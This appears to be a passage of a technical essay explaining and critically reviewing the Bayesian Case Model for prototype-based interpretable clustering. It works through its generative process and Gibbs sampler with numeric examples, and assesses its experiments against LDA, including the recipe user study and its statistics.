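# Bayesian case models that people can inspect and correct, and the case for interactive explanation

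## Background: examples, clusters and explanations

Clustering means sorting items into groups when nobody has labelled the groups in advance. For example, a teacher of introductory Python may receive several hundred solutions to the same exercise, a function that multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One student writes a loop with a counter, another builds a list of products and then sums it, and another does everything in a single line. In *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, Kim (2015) describes how marking a course of this size takes hours, and how many teachers write their marking scheme after reading a small random sample of the solutions. A program that grouped the solutions would let the teacher read a few from each group instead. Which groups are useful depends on the teacher. Someone who has just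 taught loops may want the programs sorted by kind of loop, while a colleague who cares about coding habits may want to separate students who check their input from students who don't.

Kim, Rudin and Shah introduced the Bayesian Case Model (BCM) in *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015). BCM is a statistical clustering method that describes each group by an example, which is one of its real members, and by the features that matter for that group. In her doctoral thesis, Kim developed an interactive version (iBCM), in which a user can replace the example or the features and the program then regroups the data. Both models combine case-based reasoning, from artificial intelligence and psychology, with mixture models, from statistics.

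### Reasoning from cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by comparing it with stored past cases. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. He can reuse the earlier diagnosis and treatment if the symptoms prompted the memory, but not if the patient's hair colour did. A useful comparison therefore requires some idea of which features matter, as well as a past case. Voskoglou (2014), in *A stochastic model for Case-Based Reasoning*, describes the process in four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it fails, and retain whatever may help next time. A physician whose first treatment fails may adjust it, or return to the retrieval step and recall a similar earlier failure.

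Computer programs of this kind go back to Roger Schank's group at Yale in the early 1980s. Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza count as the first, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. The approach also had a philosophical motive. Wittgenstein had observed that everyday concepts such as bird or chair are hard to define by necessary and sufficient features, and representing a concept by its instances is one way around this difficulty.

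Kim and colleagues cite studies of the fire service as evidence that people reason from examples. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviewers identified 156 moments at which an officer could have acted differently. They had expected to hear about hard choices, but found signs that the officer had weighed two options against each other in fewer than 12 per cent of these moments. In 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew from experience what to do. Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision.

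One of their cases shows how a failure to recognize a situation can guide a decision. An officer led his men into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house grew intensely hot and very quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The seat of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest that he reacted to the mismatch between the scene and the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

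The study is limited by its reliance on the officers' memories, in a few cases of incidents more than five years old. The team did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision alike, and it did not study whether the decisions were correct. The study is also a difficult basis for a clustering model, because the interviewers asked specifically about single remembered incidents and found only three that had played a part in a decision. One officer, for example, saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise the cases had merged in the officers' memories, and after hundreds of house fires no particular one stood out.

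So a prototype in Klein's sense blends many experiences, whereas a prototype in BCM is one real data point. The fire study is good evidence that experts recognise types, but weaker evidence that a single real example is the best way to convey a type to someone else. However, Klein and colleagues expected specific past cases to matter more to less experienced officers, and Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological work by Anderson in which people used past cases as models early in learning. A person looking at an unfamiliar dataset is more like a learner than an experienced officer.

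### Classification and clustering

In classification, a program learns from items with known labels and then labels new ones. The simplest case-based classifier finds the stored case most similar to the new item and copies that case's label. Because the true labels exist, anyone can count how often the program is right.

Clustering can't be checked this way. Suppose we have eight cards, two each of red circles, red triangles, yellow circles and yellow triangles. (Kim used larger sets of such shapes in her experiments.) If the red cards are already labelled "A" and the yellow ones "B", a program can learn that colour decides the label, and we can test it on a ninth card. If the cards have no labels and the program is told only to make two groups, we have nothing to test its answer against. Case-based reasoning alone does not help, because it needs solutions for its past cases and, as Kim and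 colleagues point out, does not discover the structure of unlabelled data.

### Mixture models and LDA

A mixture model is a probability model in which data come from several hidden groups. Each group has its own probabilities for the values of each feature. For example, one group might produce red cards nine times in ten and circles half the time. The model describes how the groups produce cards, and statistical inference works backwards from the observed cards to the groups that could plausibly have produced them.

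Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) is the best-known model of this family for text, and Kim and colleagues later compared their own model with it. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) treat each document as its own mixture of groups, so an article about the cost of a stadium may draw some of its words from a group about sport and others from a group about money. In the card example, a card's colour may come from one group and its shape from another.

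LDA describes a group by a list of probabilities. For a group of the four red cards, the list might be red 0.83, yellow 0.17, circle 0.5, triangle 0.5. Four numbers are easy to read, but a group of documents needs one for every word in the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues argue that even people trained in machine learning may struggle with such output when a group spreads over many features. BCM would describe the same four cards by one particular red circle and a note that colour is the feature that matters.

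### Priors, pseudo-counts and Gibbs sampling

The figure for red is 0.83, even though all four cards in the group are red, because the model is Bayesian. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before anyone looks at the data, and updates it using the data to get a posterior. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true.

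When the unknown is itself a list of probabilities, as it is for each feature of each group, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution. The easiest way to understand it is as a set of pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that one adds to the real ones. If a group has *n* items, *n(v)* of them have value *v*, the feature has *V* possible values, and each value gets a pseudo-count of λ, then the estimated probability of *v* is

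(*n(v)* + λ) / (*n* + *V*λ).

For four red cards, two possible colours and λ = 1, this gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6, or 0.83, which leaves some probability for a yellow card. With λ = 100 the estimate would be 104/204, barely above a half, because four real cards are few compared with two hundred imaginary ones. The pseudo-counts need not be equal, and BCM assigns larger ones to the values of its chosen example. Pseudo-counts well below 1 favour lists in which a few values take nearly all the probability, as Fox (2014) illustrates in lecture slides on topic models. This is useful for the mixture within each document if one expects most documents to draw on only a few groups.

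Eight cards can be divided between two groups in 256 ways, few enough for a computer to list, but the number doubles with each added card, and listing them all soon becomes impractical. Gibbs sampling instead searches for the groups by redrawing each hidden variable in turn, given the current values of the others. The program starts by assigning every card to a group at random. It then takes one card and redraws its group at random, with probabilities set by how well the card fits each group as the groups now stand. It does the same for each of the other cards, and goes through the whole set many times.

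Suppose group A currently holds one red circle and two red triangles, group B holds the four yellow cards, and the other red circle is in hand. With pseudo-counts of 1 throughout, the weight of a group is its size plus one, times its estimated probability of red, times its estimated probability of a circle:

- for group A, 4 × 4/5 × 2/5 = 1.28;
- for group B, 5 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.42.

The card therefore goes to A about three times in four. The method allows the occasional draw for B so that the program can get out of a poor grouping. Over a long enough run, each grouping comes up in proportion to its posterior probability. This version, which works from counts alone and never draws the groups' probabilities, is called collapsed Gibbs sampling. Kim and colleagues use it for BCM because it tends to settle quickly in mixture models. In BCM, as in LDA, the program redraws a group for each feature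 of an item rather than for the whole item.

### Why several groupings can fit equally well

With so few cards, we can calculate exactly how well a grouping fits. The table gives the probability of the eight cards under three ways of splitting them into two groups of four, again with pseudo-counts of 1.

| Grouping | Colours within a group | Shapes within a group | Probability of all eight cards |
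|---|---|---|---|
| Red / yellow | all the same: 1/5 | two and two: 1/30 | (1/150)² = 1/22,500 |
| Circles / triangles | two and two: 1/30 | all the same: 1/5 | (1/150)² = 1/22,500 |
| Red circles and yellow triangles / the rest | two and two: 1/30 | two and two: 1/30 | (1/900)² = 1/810,000 |

Given the data, the last grouping is 36 times less probable than grouping by colour or by shape. Colour and shape are exactly tied, and more cards in the same proportions would not break the tie. Two runs of the sampler from different random starts may well give different answers, and the model's score gives no reason to prefer either one.

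Kim built the datasets for one of her experiments to have ties of this sort, but she also describes how the problem arises in business. A shop that wants to match its sales staff to customers could cluster its purchase records by type of goods or by customers' home region, and the two groupings might score equally well. If the shop has already organised its staff by region, which the purchase records don't show, the regional grouping is much cheaper to put to use.

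Exact ties must be rare in real data, but the same difficulty arises when the user needs a grouping with a somewhat lower score. A programmer could write the preference into the model by hand, but Kim objects that this takes machine learning expertise and that the work does not carry over to the next application. She proposes letting the person who knows the groups' purpose tell the model directly.

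### Inspecting, predicting and changing a model

To correct a model, a person has to be able to change it. This is different from being able to inspect or predict it, which is what people often have in mind when they call a model understandable. Inspecting a model means looking at its parts, such as the probabilities in a group or the example that represents the group. Predicting it means saying in advance what it will do with a new item. Changing it means altering one of its parts so that its results change.

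A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Readers can inspect every number in an LDA model of a newspaper archive, but few could use those numbers to predict where a new article would fall. Someone who has watched a program sort fifty cards by colour can guess where the next red card will go without seeing any probabilities. A button that restarts the sampler gives the user a new grouping but teaches her nothing about the old one.

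By Kim's account, earlier systems mostly served one purpose at a time. In active learning, the program chooses items for people to label and updates itself from their answers, but it was not designed to make the result understandable. Many visualisation tools help people understand a clustering but don't let them change it. TEIRESIAS, an older expert system by Davis and colleagues, came closer to a conversation. It explained its results to a human expert, asked questions, accepted new rules and checked them for consistency with its existing ones, but it did not learn from large datasets.

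A static explanation, such as a picture of a clustering or a printed sheet with one example card for each group, appears once, and the user cannot question or change it. An interactive explanation, such as those TEIRESIAS gives, responds when the user queries, explores or corrects it. For example, the user might mark shape as important and see the cards regroup, or ask why a certain card is not in group B and get an answer that leaves the model unchanged. Kim uses "interaction" more narrowly in her thesis, to mean that people can modify the examples and the important features of the groups.

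## How the Bayesian Case Model groups data around real examples

The examples and important features that users can change in Kim's interactive system are hidden variables in BCM. The program estimates them together with the groups, so a group and its example affect each other. A simpler method would form the groups first and then pick an item to illustrate each one. Kim and colleagues presented BCM at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2014. Kim, Rudin and Shah's technical report *Latent Case Model* (May 2014) describes the same model under an earlier name.

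The paper illustrates the idea with films. Someone who likes the same horror films as we do is a good guide to horror films, even if her taste in cartoons differs from ours. The model might therefore build one person's viewing profile from the horror films of a typical horror fan and the action films of a typical action fan.

### The generative process

Like LDA, BCM is a procedure for producing data. There are *N* observations, each with *P* features, and *S* groups, where the user fixes *S* in advance. In the card example, the observations are cards and the features are colour, shape and so on. For each group *s*, the procedure has three steps:

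1. Choose a prototype *p(s)* from the *N* observations, all equally likely.
2. For each feature *j*, set an indicator *ω(s,j)* to 1 with probability *q* and to 0 otherwise. The features with a 1 form the subspace of the group, the set of features marked as important.
3. For each feature, draw *φ(s,j)*, a list of probabilities for the feature's possible values. It comes from a Dirichlet distribution whose pseudo-counts depend on the prototype and the subspace.

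It then produces each observation *i* in three more:

4. Draw mixture weights *π(i)*, which are *S* proportions that add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution with pseudo-counts α.
5. For each feature, draw a group *z(i,j)* according to those proportions.
6. Draw the value *x(i,j)* from the probabilities *φ* that the chosen group has for that feature.

Steps 4 to 6 are essentially LDA, and BCM adds the first three. Taken literally, the procedure is circular, because step 1 chooses among observations that step 6 has not yet produced. This is not a problem during inference, because the data already exist and *p(s)* just points to one row of the table.

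The prototype affects the rest of its group through the pseudo-counts in step 3. For each possible value *v* of a feature, the pseudo-count is

*g(v)* = λ(1 + *c* · 1[*ω* = 1 and *v* is the prototype's value]).

The bracket with the 1 in front equals one if the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. Suppose the cards come in red, yellow and blue, the prototype is red, λ = 1 and *c* = 50. If colour is in the subspace, the pseudo-counts are 51 for red and 1 each for yellow and blue, so the expected probability of red is 51/53, or 0.96, before the program has seen any other card in the group. If colour is outside the subspace, all three pseudo-counts are 1 and each colour has an expected probability of 1/3.

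For an important feature with *V* possible values, the expected probability of the prototype's value is (1 + *c*)/(*V* + *c*), which does not depend on λ. Instead, λ determines how much data it takes to change that expectation. With λ = 2, the pseudo-counts become 102, 2 and 2, which still give 0.96, but it takes twice as much data to change it by the same amount. In the text of their paper, Kim and colleagues give the larger pseudo-count as λ + *c*, which agrees with their formula only when λ = 1.

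They also write that the values of unimportant features are generated "arbitrarily according to the prior", but these features can still affect which items belong to a group. The program learns from the data one list of probabilities per feature for each group, whether or not the feature is in the group's subspace. If colour is outside a group's subspace and the group has six red cards, two yellow and two blue, its estimated probability of red is (6 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 0.54, so a new red card is still more likely to join it than a blue one. The subspace contains the features on which the group closely copies its prototype.

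### The smiley faces

Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 240 drawings of smiley faces, which vary in colour, face shape, and type of eyes and mouth. The drawings fall into three groups, each defined by two features. Green colour and a square face define the first, orange colour and the shape of the eyes define the second, and the eyes and mouth define the third.

LDA and BCM find the same two leading features for every group but present them differently. For the first group, LDA's three most probable values have probabilities of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12, while BCM shows one green square face and marks colour and shape as important. LDA could be restricted so that each group centred on single values of a few features. Kim and colleagues accept that this would take about as little memory as BCM, but it would not supply a complete face.

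The example shows what BCM's output looks like but little about how well BCM works. The team generated the faces using BCM's own generative process, with α = 0.1, *q* = 0.5, λ = 1 and *c* = 50, and a method should do well on data that satisfy its assumptions exactly.

Kim and colleagues also claim that BCM improves on LDA by not treating the features within a group as independent. They argue that LDA could easily produce a face whose eyes and nose overlap, whereas BCM would tend to copy a combination from a real face. The six steps support a weaker version of this claim. Once *φ* and the assignments are fixed, step 6 draws each feature separately, just as LDA does. The features are connected through the prototype, whose values occurred together in a real example. A BCM group therefore centres on a possible face, at least in its important features, while the most probable values of an LDA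 group may never have appeared together.

### Redrawing the assignments

BCM's collapsed Gibbs sampler integrates out *φ* and *π* and samples only the assignments *z*, the indicators *ω* and the prototypes *p*.

The weight for putting feature *j* of observation *i* into group *s* is

(α + *n(i,s)*) × (*g(x)* + *m(x)*) / (Σ*g(v)* + *m*).

Here *x* is the observation's value for this feature, and *n(i,s)* is the number of its other features currently in group *s*. *m(x)* is the number of other observations in the group with the same value for feature *j*, *m* is the number with any value, and the sum runs over all possible values *v*. The first factor makes the features of one observation more likely to share a group. The fraction is the estimated probability of the value in that group.

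Suppose a red card has four features, and three of them are currently in group B. The program has to redraw the group for its colour. Group A has a red prototype, colour is in its subspace, and it currently contains the colours of ten other cards, all red. Group B does not have colour in its subspace, and it contains four reds, three yellows and three blues. With α = 1, the weights are

- for group A, 1 × 61/63 = 0.97;
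- for group B, 4 × 5/13 = 1.54.

The colour goes to A with a probability of 39 per cent, which would make the card a mixture of the two groups. With α = 0.01, the probability is less than 1 per cent. A small α therefore keeps nearly all of an observation's features in one group, so each observation effectively has one prototype.

In the version that Kim and colleagues print, the sum in the denominator runs over the groups. This looks like a misprint, because the fraction estimates the probability of one colour, and the estimates for all the colours in a group must add up to one, which they do only if the sum runs over the colours. The technical report and Kim's thesis contain the same formula. Their formula also has α/*S* where the formula above has α, although the text treats α as the pseudo-count of a single group. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results therefore has to decide which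 of the two the reported values refer to.

### Redrawing the subspace

To decide whether a feature is important to a group, the program compares how probable the group's values are under the two sets of pseudo-counts. The weights are

- for *ω* = 1, *q* × B(*g₁* + *m*)/B(*g₁*);
- for *ω* = 0, (1 − *q*) × B(*g₀* + *m*)/B(*g₀*).

In these formulas, *m* is the list of counts for the feature's values, and *g₁* and *g₀* are the pseudo-counts when the feature is inside and outside the subspace, respectively. B is the multivariate Beta function, the product of the gamma functions of the entries divided by the gamma function of their sum. The printed formula omits the brackets around 1 − *q*, apparently another misprint, since without them the second weight would be one minus a product and could be negative.

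Taking the cards one at a time and updating the counts gives the same ratios without gamma functions. For ten red cards with a red prototype and colour in the subspace, the first card is red with probability 51/53, the second with probability 52/54, and so on to 60/62. Most of the terms cancel, and the product is (51 × 52)/(61 × 62), or 0.70. With colour outside the subspace, the probabilities run from 1/3 to 10/12, and their product is 2/132, or 0.015. Multiplying these products by 0.8 and 0.2, the prior probabilities when *q* = 0.8, gives 0.56 and 0.003. The program therefore marks colour as important with probability 0.995.

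The table repeats the calculation for groups that match the red prototype less well.

| Red, yellow, blue | Probability of the colours, if important | Probability of the colours, if not | Chance that colour is marked important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.995 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.82 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.39 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 |

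When eight of the ten cards are red, the colours hardly favour either answer, and the 0.82 comes almost entirely from the prior. It would be 0.54 with *q* = 0.5 and 0.12 with *q* = 0.1. The size of the group matters too. With *q* = 0.8 again, if a hundred cards split 80, 10 and 10, the proportions are the same but the chance falls to 0.26. Pseudo-counts of 51, 1 and 1 amount to a prediction that about 96 per cent of the group will match the prototype, and a hundred cards are enough to show that 80 per cent falls short of that.

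The formula does not depend on the other groups, so a feature counts as important when the group matches its prototype on that feature, even if the feature is not distinctive. If every card in the collection were the same size, size would be important in every group, although it would not help anyone tell the groups apart. Kim and colleagues saw an effect of this when they ran BCM on pictures of handwritten digits. In the early iterations, the subspaces covered the edges of the pictures, where nearly all digits are blank. Later they covered areas that help define a digit, including some blank ones, such as the space on the left of a 7 where a 9 would have its loop.

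### Redrawing the prototype

Kim and colleagues say they also redraw the prototypes, but they do not print the formula, which can be derived from the same quantities. Every observation has the same prior probability of being the prototype, so a candidate's weight is the probability of the group's data with that candidate as prototype. This is the product, over all features, of the ratios B(*g* + *m*)/B(*g*) from the last step.

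Most of the product cancels. A feature outside the subspace has the same pseudo-counts whichever candidate we try, so it contributes the same factor to all of them. For an important feature, the candidates differ only in which value receives the extra λ*c* pseudo-counts. Write *k* for the number of observations in the group that share the candidate's value on that feature. After we remove everything that is the same for all candidates, the weight of a candidate is the product over the important features of

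Γ(λ(1 + *c*) + *k*) Γ(λ) / [Γ(λ(1 + *c*)) Γ(λ + *k*)].

If λ = 1 and *c* is a whole number, this is (*c* + *k*)!/(*c*! *k*!), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *c* + *k*. With *c* = 50 and a group of eight red cards, one yellow and one blue, a red candidate gets a factor of about 1.9 billion for colour (58 choose 8) and a yellow one gets 51. The red candidate is therefore about 38 million times more probable, other things being equal. A prototype will almost always have the majority value on each important feature if some observation has all of those values. If none does, a better match on one feature can make up for a worse match on another.

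Kim and colleagues define a group's prototype as the observation with the highest posterior probability. Two observations that agree on every important feature are equally probable, and when several tie for the highest, Kim and colleagues choose one arbitrarily, so the prototype may not be typical in other respects. If only colour is important to a group, its prototype may be a red triangle even if most of its cards are circles. A reader who sees the whole card but not the subspace could easily draw the wrong conclusion about shape. In their recipe experiment, Kim and colleagues showed participants the prototypes without the subspaces.

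The candidates also include observations that currently belong to other groups. An observation that matches a group on all its important features will usually belong to that group, but the formula doesn't require this.

### Accuracy on digits and newsgroups

Kim and colleagues tested whether the added structure makes the groups worse. They compared BCM with LDA on two standard labeled datasets, though neither method uses the labels to form its groups. One dataset contains 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. The team reduced the grey values, which run from 0 to 255, to seven levels and treated each pixel as a feature. The other dataset is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups.

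| | Handwritten digits | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per class | 10 to 70 | 100 to 450 |
| Number of groups, *S* | 10 | 4 |
| Other settings | α = 0.01, λ = 1, *c* = 50, *q* = 0.8 | the same |
| Iterations | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each method first grouped the data. The team then gave the results to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples, and measured how often it predicted the right label. With 70 pictures of each digit, BCM and the SVM reached an accuracy of 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.03. LDA and the SVM reached 0.76 on the full set of digits, which suggests that BCM needed less data for the same result. On the full 20 Newsgroups data, LDA and the SVM reached 0.68, in line with an earlier result for that combination. Kim and colleagues plot the direct comparisons at each sample size and conclude that BCM is comparable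 to LDA or better on both datasets.

BCM's accuracy on the digits can also be measured without an SVM. Every prototype is a real picture with a true label, so one can give its label to all the observations in its group and count how many are right. Kim reports that about 70 per cent are. LDA has no prototypes, so it can't be scored this way.

These 2014 results compare BCM only with LDA. They are reasonable evidence that someone who would otherwise use LDA loses little accuracy by choosing BCM. They are weaker evidence of how well BCM would do on its own with unlabelled data. According to the paper, both methods started from the same initial labels, half of which "were incorrect and randomly mixed". Sharing the labels kept the comparison fair, but the other half were presumably correct, so both methods had information about the true classes that a user with unlabelled data would not have.

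Some other details of the tests are unclear. A conference reviewer asked what the SVM was for and whether it classified held-out data. Kim and colleagues promised a fuller description, but the published paper adds little beyond the type of SVM. The paper also gives λ = 1, while the technical report gives λ = 2 for what seem to be the same runs, with the same accuracy figures.

Accounts also conflict on whether BCM separates the digits 3 and 5, which share many pixels. The paper says a picture of the sampler's progress shows how BCM learns to separate them. But in the technical report, Kim and colleagues write that the two digits usually end up in the same group, and Kim's thesis also describes a single group of 5s and 3s. The published sentence is probably wrong, because the accounts before and after it agree.

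On the newsgroups, the accuracy without an SVM jumped up and down between iterations. Another reviewer took this as a sign that the sampler had not settled. Kim and colleagues replied that the posterior probability has several peaks and that a settled sampler would keep moving between them. They noted that the highest accuracy recurred at the same level, as one would expect if the sampler kept returning to one of the peaks. This is plausible, but the way they measured accuracy could also have produced jumps. Each group takes the label of its prototype. If two messages from different newsgroups agree on all the important features, the program can switch the prototype from one to the other at any time, which changes the predicted label of every message in the group even though the group is the same. In either case, someone who wants an explanation of the groups has to choose one iteration,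 and without true labels she can't tell which iterations are accurate.

### Limits of the model

BCM needs features with a limited number of distinct values, and its basic form treats any two different values as equally different. If a prototype's pixel has grey level 6, a pixel at level 5 is as much a mismatch as a blank one. Kim and colleagues suggest loosening the exact match in *g* so that every value within some distance of the prototype's value receives the extra pseudo-counts, but their published tests use the exact match.

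Continuous measurements must be divided into ranges before BCM can use them. When Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) compared BCM with their own model on medical records in *Bayesian Patchworks*, they divided cholesterol readings at 240 and 260, so readings of 239 and 241 count as different, while 150 and 239 count as the same.

The number of groups is also fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues used ten for the digits and four for the newsgroups, and note that an extension could estimate the number from the data. They tested how the other constants affect accuracy on the digits, varying λ from 0.1 to 25, *c* from 25 to 125 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.8, and found accuracy "not too sensitive" within a reasonable range. But they measured the SVM's accuracy, which can stay the same while the explanation changes. In the card example, a feature with eight matches out of ten has a 0.82 chance of being marked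 as important when *q* is 0.8, but a 0.12 chance when *q* is 0.1.

The test also left out *S* and α, which mattered in Moghaddass and Rudin's comparison. They used records of 274 patients, some with heart disease, and of 162 breast cancer patients, half of whom had had a recurrence. For each set of records, they divided the patients into five parts and predicted the outcomes in each part after training on the other four.

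| Method | Accuracy, heart disease | Accuracy, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| BCM, 4 groups, α = 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| BCM, 4 groups, α = 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BCM, 8 groups, α = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| BCM, 8 groups, α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 0.83 | 0.78 |

BCM does about as well as logistic regression, a standard method that predicts from a weighted sum of the features, when it has four groups, but much worse with eight groups and the α that Kim and colleagues used in their accuracy tests. In a third dataset, on whether diabetes patients soon returned to hospital, BCM reached about 77 per cent with either number of groups, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 83. Moghaddass and Rudin were promoting a different model and may not have tried hard to find good settings for BCM, although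 Rudin is one of its inventors. The drop at least shows that *S* and α need to be chosen carefully. Kim and colleagues call α = 1 the natural setting, but used 0.1 for the smiley faces and 0.01 for the accuracy tests.

Different random starts can lead to different groupings, partly because of ties like the one between colour and shape in the eight cards. The prototypes probably make this worse. Once a group has formed around a red prototype, a yellow one is so improbable that the sampler will rarely select it. Kim notes in her thesis that re-estimating the variables may find only a locally good solution, which is better than similar solutions but not necessarily better than very different ones.

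BCM is slow compared with ordinary classifiers. For 700 images of digits with 256 features each, one iteration redraws 179,200 assignments, each with a choice of ten groups, and the experiments ran for a thousand iterations. Moghaddass and Rudin found their own model slightly slower than BCM and much slower than the other methods they tried, which implies that BCM was also slower than those methods. When a reviewer asked Kim and colleagues whether they had tried a very large dataset, they cited only the recipe data, which they described as moderately sized.

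### Explaining the groups and explaining the prediction

BCM forms its groups without using labels. To predict a label, such as whether a patient has heart disease, Kim and colleagues pass the mixture weights *π* to a separate classifier such as an SVM. The classifier then receives just *S* inputs for each observation, which are the observation's shares in each group. The prototypes and subspaces explain the groups, but not how the classifier uses the shares.

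A prototype's diagnosis can mislead a reader about what the program will predict. Suppose BCM has found three groups of patients, and a new patient's shares in them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The prototype of the first group had heart disease and the other two prototypes did not. A doctor who sees that the patient most resembles someone with heart disease would expect the program to predict heart disease. But the classifier does not take the prototypes' diagnoses as input. It learns its weights from all the patients, and if the first group mixes sick and healthy people and nearly everyone in the second is healthy, the weights might be 0.5, −3 and −1. The patient's score is then 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.7, which logistic regression converts to a 33 per cent chance of heart disease. The program predicts that the patient is healthy, mainly because of a group that accounts for less than a third of her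 record.

With a linear classifier and only a few groups, one could print the weights next to the prototypes and let the doctor follow the sum. This would work less well with many groups or a more complicated classifier. Moghaddass and Rudin add that the estimated *π* is not directly interpretable because the prototypes are not fixed. If the program averages a patient's shares over many iterations, and the first group's prototype changes between them, a share of 0.6 in that group does not refer to any particular past patient.

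Another option is to skip the classifier and give each observation the label of its prototype, as Kim and colleagues did in their second test on the digits. The prototype is then the actual reason for the prediction. This method was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best reported result with the SVM.

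## Whether showing prototypes helps people understand the clusters

BCM's prototypes are meant to help people understand the clusters, but a classifier's accuracy on digits and newsgroups doesn't measure whether they do. Kim and colleagues therefore included an experiment in which people sorted recipes.

### The recipe experiment

The recipes came from the Computer Cooking Contest, a public dataset. Kim and colleagues chose them because sorting dishes into groups requires a clear explanation of the groups but no special training. Participants saw the ingredients of a new dish, without its name or instructions, and had to assign it to one of four to six groups. Each group also appeared as a list of ingredients. In the BCM condition, the list came from the group's prototype recipe, again without its name. In the LDA condition, it contained the group's most probable ingredients and was as long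 as the corresponding prototype's list.

A screenshot in Kim's thesis shows one of the questions. The new dish's ingredients include peach, flour, egg, cream cheese, sour cream and vanilla. One of the four groups has an example with crackers, cream cheese, sour cream, egg and pie filling, and another has one with vinegar, apple, cranberry, ginger and raisins. Someone who recognises the first example as a cheesecake will probably choose that group.

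Twenty-four people took part, with an average age of 27. Each answered eight questions with BCM's prototypes and eight with LDA's lists, for a total of 384 answers. Half the participants started with BCM and half with LDA, so that practice would not favour either method.

Participants chose the right group 85.9 per cent of the time with BCM and 71.3 per cent with LDA. They averaged 32 seconds per question and took 3 per cent longer with BCM, but this difference was not significant. Participants showed no significant preference for either method in a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that participants did not notice they were doing better with prototypes, although a questionnaire of 24 people could easily have missed a modest preference.

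The comparison was fair to LDA in one respect. Kim and colleagues reran LDA from different starting points until they could see the true groups in its output, so participants did not see an unlucky run. The two displays also had the same format, so BCM's advantage can't come from a shorter or more attractive presentation. BCM probably did better because it showed the ingredients of a real recipe, which belong together. An LDA list might include both butter and oil because half the recipes in the group use one and half use the other, which makes it harder to guess the dish.

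### What the experiment left out

Kim and colleagues write that the experiment shows the benefit of "prototypes and subspace feature indicators", but participants never saw the subspaces. This matters because the prototypes share ingredients. The chili group's prototype has ten ingredients, and its subspace consists of beer, chili powder and tomato. It contains five of the eight ingredients in the pasta group's prototype: garlic, oil, pepper, salt and tomato. Participants had to work out for themselves that basil was a better clue than salt. Marking the subspaces might have helped them do this. It might also have drawn their attention to tomato, which is important to the chili group but does not distinguish it from pasta.

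The explanations were static, and Kim tested interaction separately with iBCM. Kim and colleagues compared the prototypes only with LDA's lists, not with a randomly chosen recipe from each group or with three recipes instead of one. If a random recipe had worked just as well, the benefit would have come from showing real examples, and BCM's method of choosing them would have added nothing.

The recipes were also clear cases. Kim and an independent analyst labelled every recipe by hand to establish the right answers. They agreed on all of them, and both BCM and LDA assigned the same labels. A participant who knew a lot about food could therefore answer correctly without learning anything about how the model grouped recipes. To distinguish knowledge of food from understanding of the clusters, the experiment would have needed some recipes that the model put in a surprising group.

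### How strong the statistical evidence is

Kim and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 12.15, with a *p*-value far below 0.001. A chi-square test compares the observed counts with those we would expect if the method made no difference. With 192 answers per method, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BCM | 165 | 27 |
| LDA | 137 | 55 |
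| Expected for each method if there were no difference | 151 | 41 |

Every count differs from its expected value by 14, so the statistic is 2 × 14²/151 + 2 × 14²/41, or 12.16. This is so close to the published figure that Kim and colleagues almost certainly pooled all the answers. The corresponding *p*-value is about 0.0005.

Pooling treats the 384 answers as if each came from a different person, when each participant gave 16. This does no harm for some differences between people, such as cooking skill. Everyone used both methods, so a good cook's skill raises both totals and cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

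People may differ in how much they gain from prototypes. One participant might improve by 40 percentage points and another get worse by 10. With only 24 participants, these differences do not average out, so the average gain depends on who took part.

The strength of the evidence for the 14.6-point difference depends on how much individual gains vary. If everyone gained equally, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, and the difference would be 3.5 standard errors from zero. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be nearly 6 points, and the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference would be about two standard errors from zero, on the border of conventional significance.

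A better test would calculate one difference for each participant and check whether the 24 differences average more than zero. Readers can't run this test because Kim and colleagues do not publish the individual scores. The result would probably hold, because individual gains would have to vary a lot to overturn it, but it is less certain than the published *p*-value implies.

The choice of recipes may also have affected the scores. Kim and colleagues do not report whether each recipe appeared with BCM for some participants and with LDA for others. If each method had its own eight recipes, the BCM set may have been easier. Replacing one recipe that half the participants get right with one that everyone gets right would raise a method's score by about six percentage points.

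### Typical cases and exceptions

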